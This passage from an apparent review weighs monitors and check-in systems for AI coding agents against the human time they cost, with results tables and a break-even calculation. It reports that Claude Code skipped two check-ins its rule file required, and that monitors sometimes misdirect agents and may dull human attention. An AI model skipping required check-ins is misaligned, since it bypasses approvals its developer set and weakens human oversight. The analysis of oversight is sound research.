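Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig on two small tasks with 11 edits in total, using simulated histories of a cautious developer and a permissive one. They compared it with Claude Code, which received the same preferences in a rule file. A language model decided which edits required a check-in.

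| Simulated developer | System | Required check-ins made | Unnecessary check-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Hedwig | 4 of 4 | 2 |
| Cautious | Claude Code | 2 of 4 | 0 |
| Permissive | Hedwig | None required | 4 |
| Permissive | Claude Code | None required | 0 |

For the cautious developer, Claude Code skipped two check-ins that its rule file explicitly required. Hedwig made all four check-ins, but it also interrupted the permissive developer four times unnecessarily. Each combination ran only once and no real users took part, so the test illustrates how Hedwig behaves but doesn't establish that it saves work.

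Shukla and colleagues estimate that an unnecessary check-in takes two seconds. That may be enough to press a key, but a developer who was busy with something else also has to understand the question and then get back to work. If this takes two minutes, four unnecessary check-ins take eight minutes instead of eight seconds.

### Smaller tasks and fresh sessions

Developers can also divide the work differently without any new software. In Kumar and colleagues' study, developers who split an issue into steps did better but wrote more prompts, and the study didn't establish whether splitting the issue took less human time.

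Laban and Hayashi's results favour listing all the requirements in a new conversation, but the experiment didn't include the time it takes a person to write that list. Writing it is probably worthwhile if the list is short and the old conversation is full of wrong assumptions.

### New work for the supervisor

The extra computing varies a great deal between these systems.

| Trial | Main outcome | Change in computing or running time |
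|---|---|---|
| *Wink* | Interventions per session | 5% fewer tokens |
| Zhao and colleagues, HiSentinel | Tasks solved | 48% more tokens with Qwen3-Coder |
| Wang and colleagues, Cadence | Tasks solved | 27% fewer tokens with one agent, 50% more with the other |
| Sharma, ContextCov | Changes without violations | 29% more time per task |
| Ma and colleagues, Zoro | Rules followed | About four times as many tokens |

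Computing is often cheap compared with a developer's time, so the human work matters more. ContextCov, for instance, produced about 66 checks per project. Reading each one for two minutes before switching it on would take over two hours, or about two minutes per task if spread over sixty tasks. Somebody also has to revise the checks when the rules change.

Harmful redirections also reduce the benefit. If each of HiSentinel's 109 beneficial interventions saved one correction and each of the 27 harmful ones caused one, the harmful ones would cancel about a quarter of the savings. The real proportion could be higher or lower, since some bad redirections are easy to undo and others send the agent in the wrong direction for an hour.

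A monitor may also make people less attentive. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors and the developer normally catches 80, so 20 get through. A monitor then removes 50 of the errors. If the developer still catches 80% of the rest, only 10 get through. But if the developer catches only 60%, 20 get through, as many as before. Below 60%, more errors would get through than without the monitor, even though the developer would be making far fewer corrections. None of these trials measured how many errors people missed with and without the system.

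### A break-even example

Suppose a developer makes ten corrections a day at six minutes each. A monitor halves the number, which saves 30 minutes. Its upkeep takes five minutes a day. Every other day, it also misdirects the agent in a way that takes ten minutes to repair, or five minutes a day on average. That leaves 20 minutes for false alarms that reach the developer:

break-even number of false alarms = (minutes saved on corrections − upkeep − repairs) / minutes per false alarm

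| Time per false alarm | Break-even number per day |
|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 600 |
| 1 minute | 20 |
| 2 minutes | 10 |
| 5 minutes | 4 |
| 15 minutes | 1.3 |

If each false alarm takes two minutes, the monitor saves time as long as it raises fewer than ten a day, or fewer than two for each correction it prevents. If each takes 15 minutes, the typical recovery time in one of the older studies of interrupted developers, even two a day would take more time than the monitor saves.

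The result also depends on which corrections the monitor prevents. Loops and failed tool calls are fairly easy for a program to detect, but they may be quick for a person to correct. If the five prevented corrections would have taken only three minutes each, the monitor saves 15 minutes instead of 30. Upkeep and repairs leave five of those minutes, which is enough to handle two false alarms at two minutes each.

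Halving corrections is also an optimistic assumption. Wink reduced interventions by 4.2%, which in this example would save about two and a half minutes a day. Meta can still save time overall because developers don't see Wink's guidance and the work of upkeep is spread across thousands of them. A small team that spent five minutes per developer each day maintaining a similar monitor would lose time even if the monitor never raised a false alarm.
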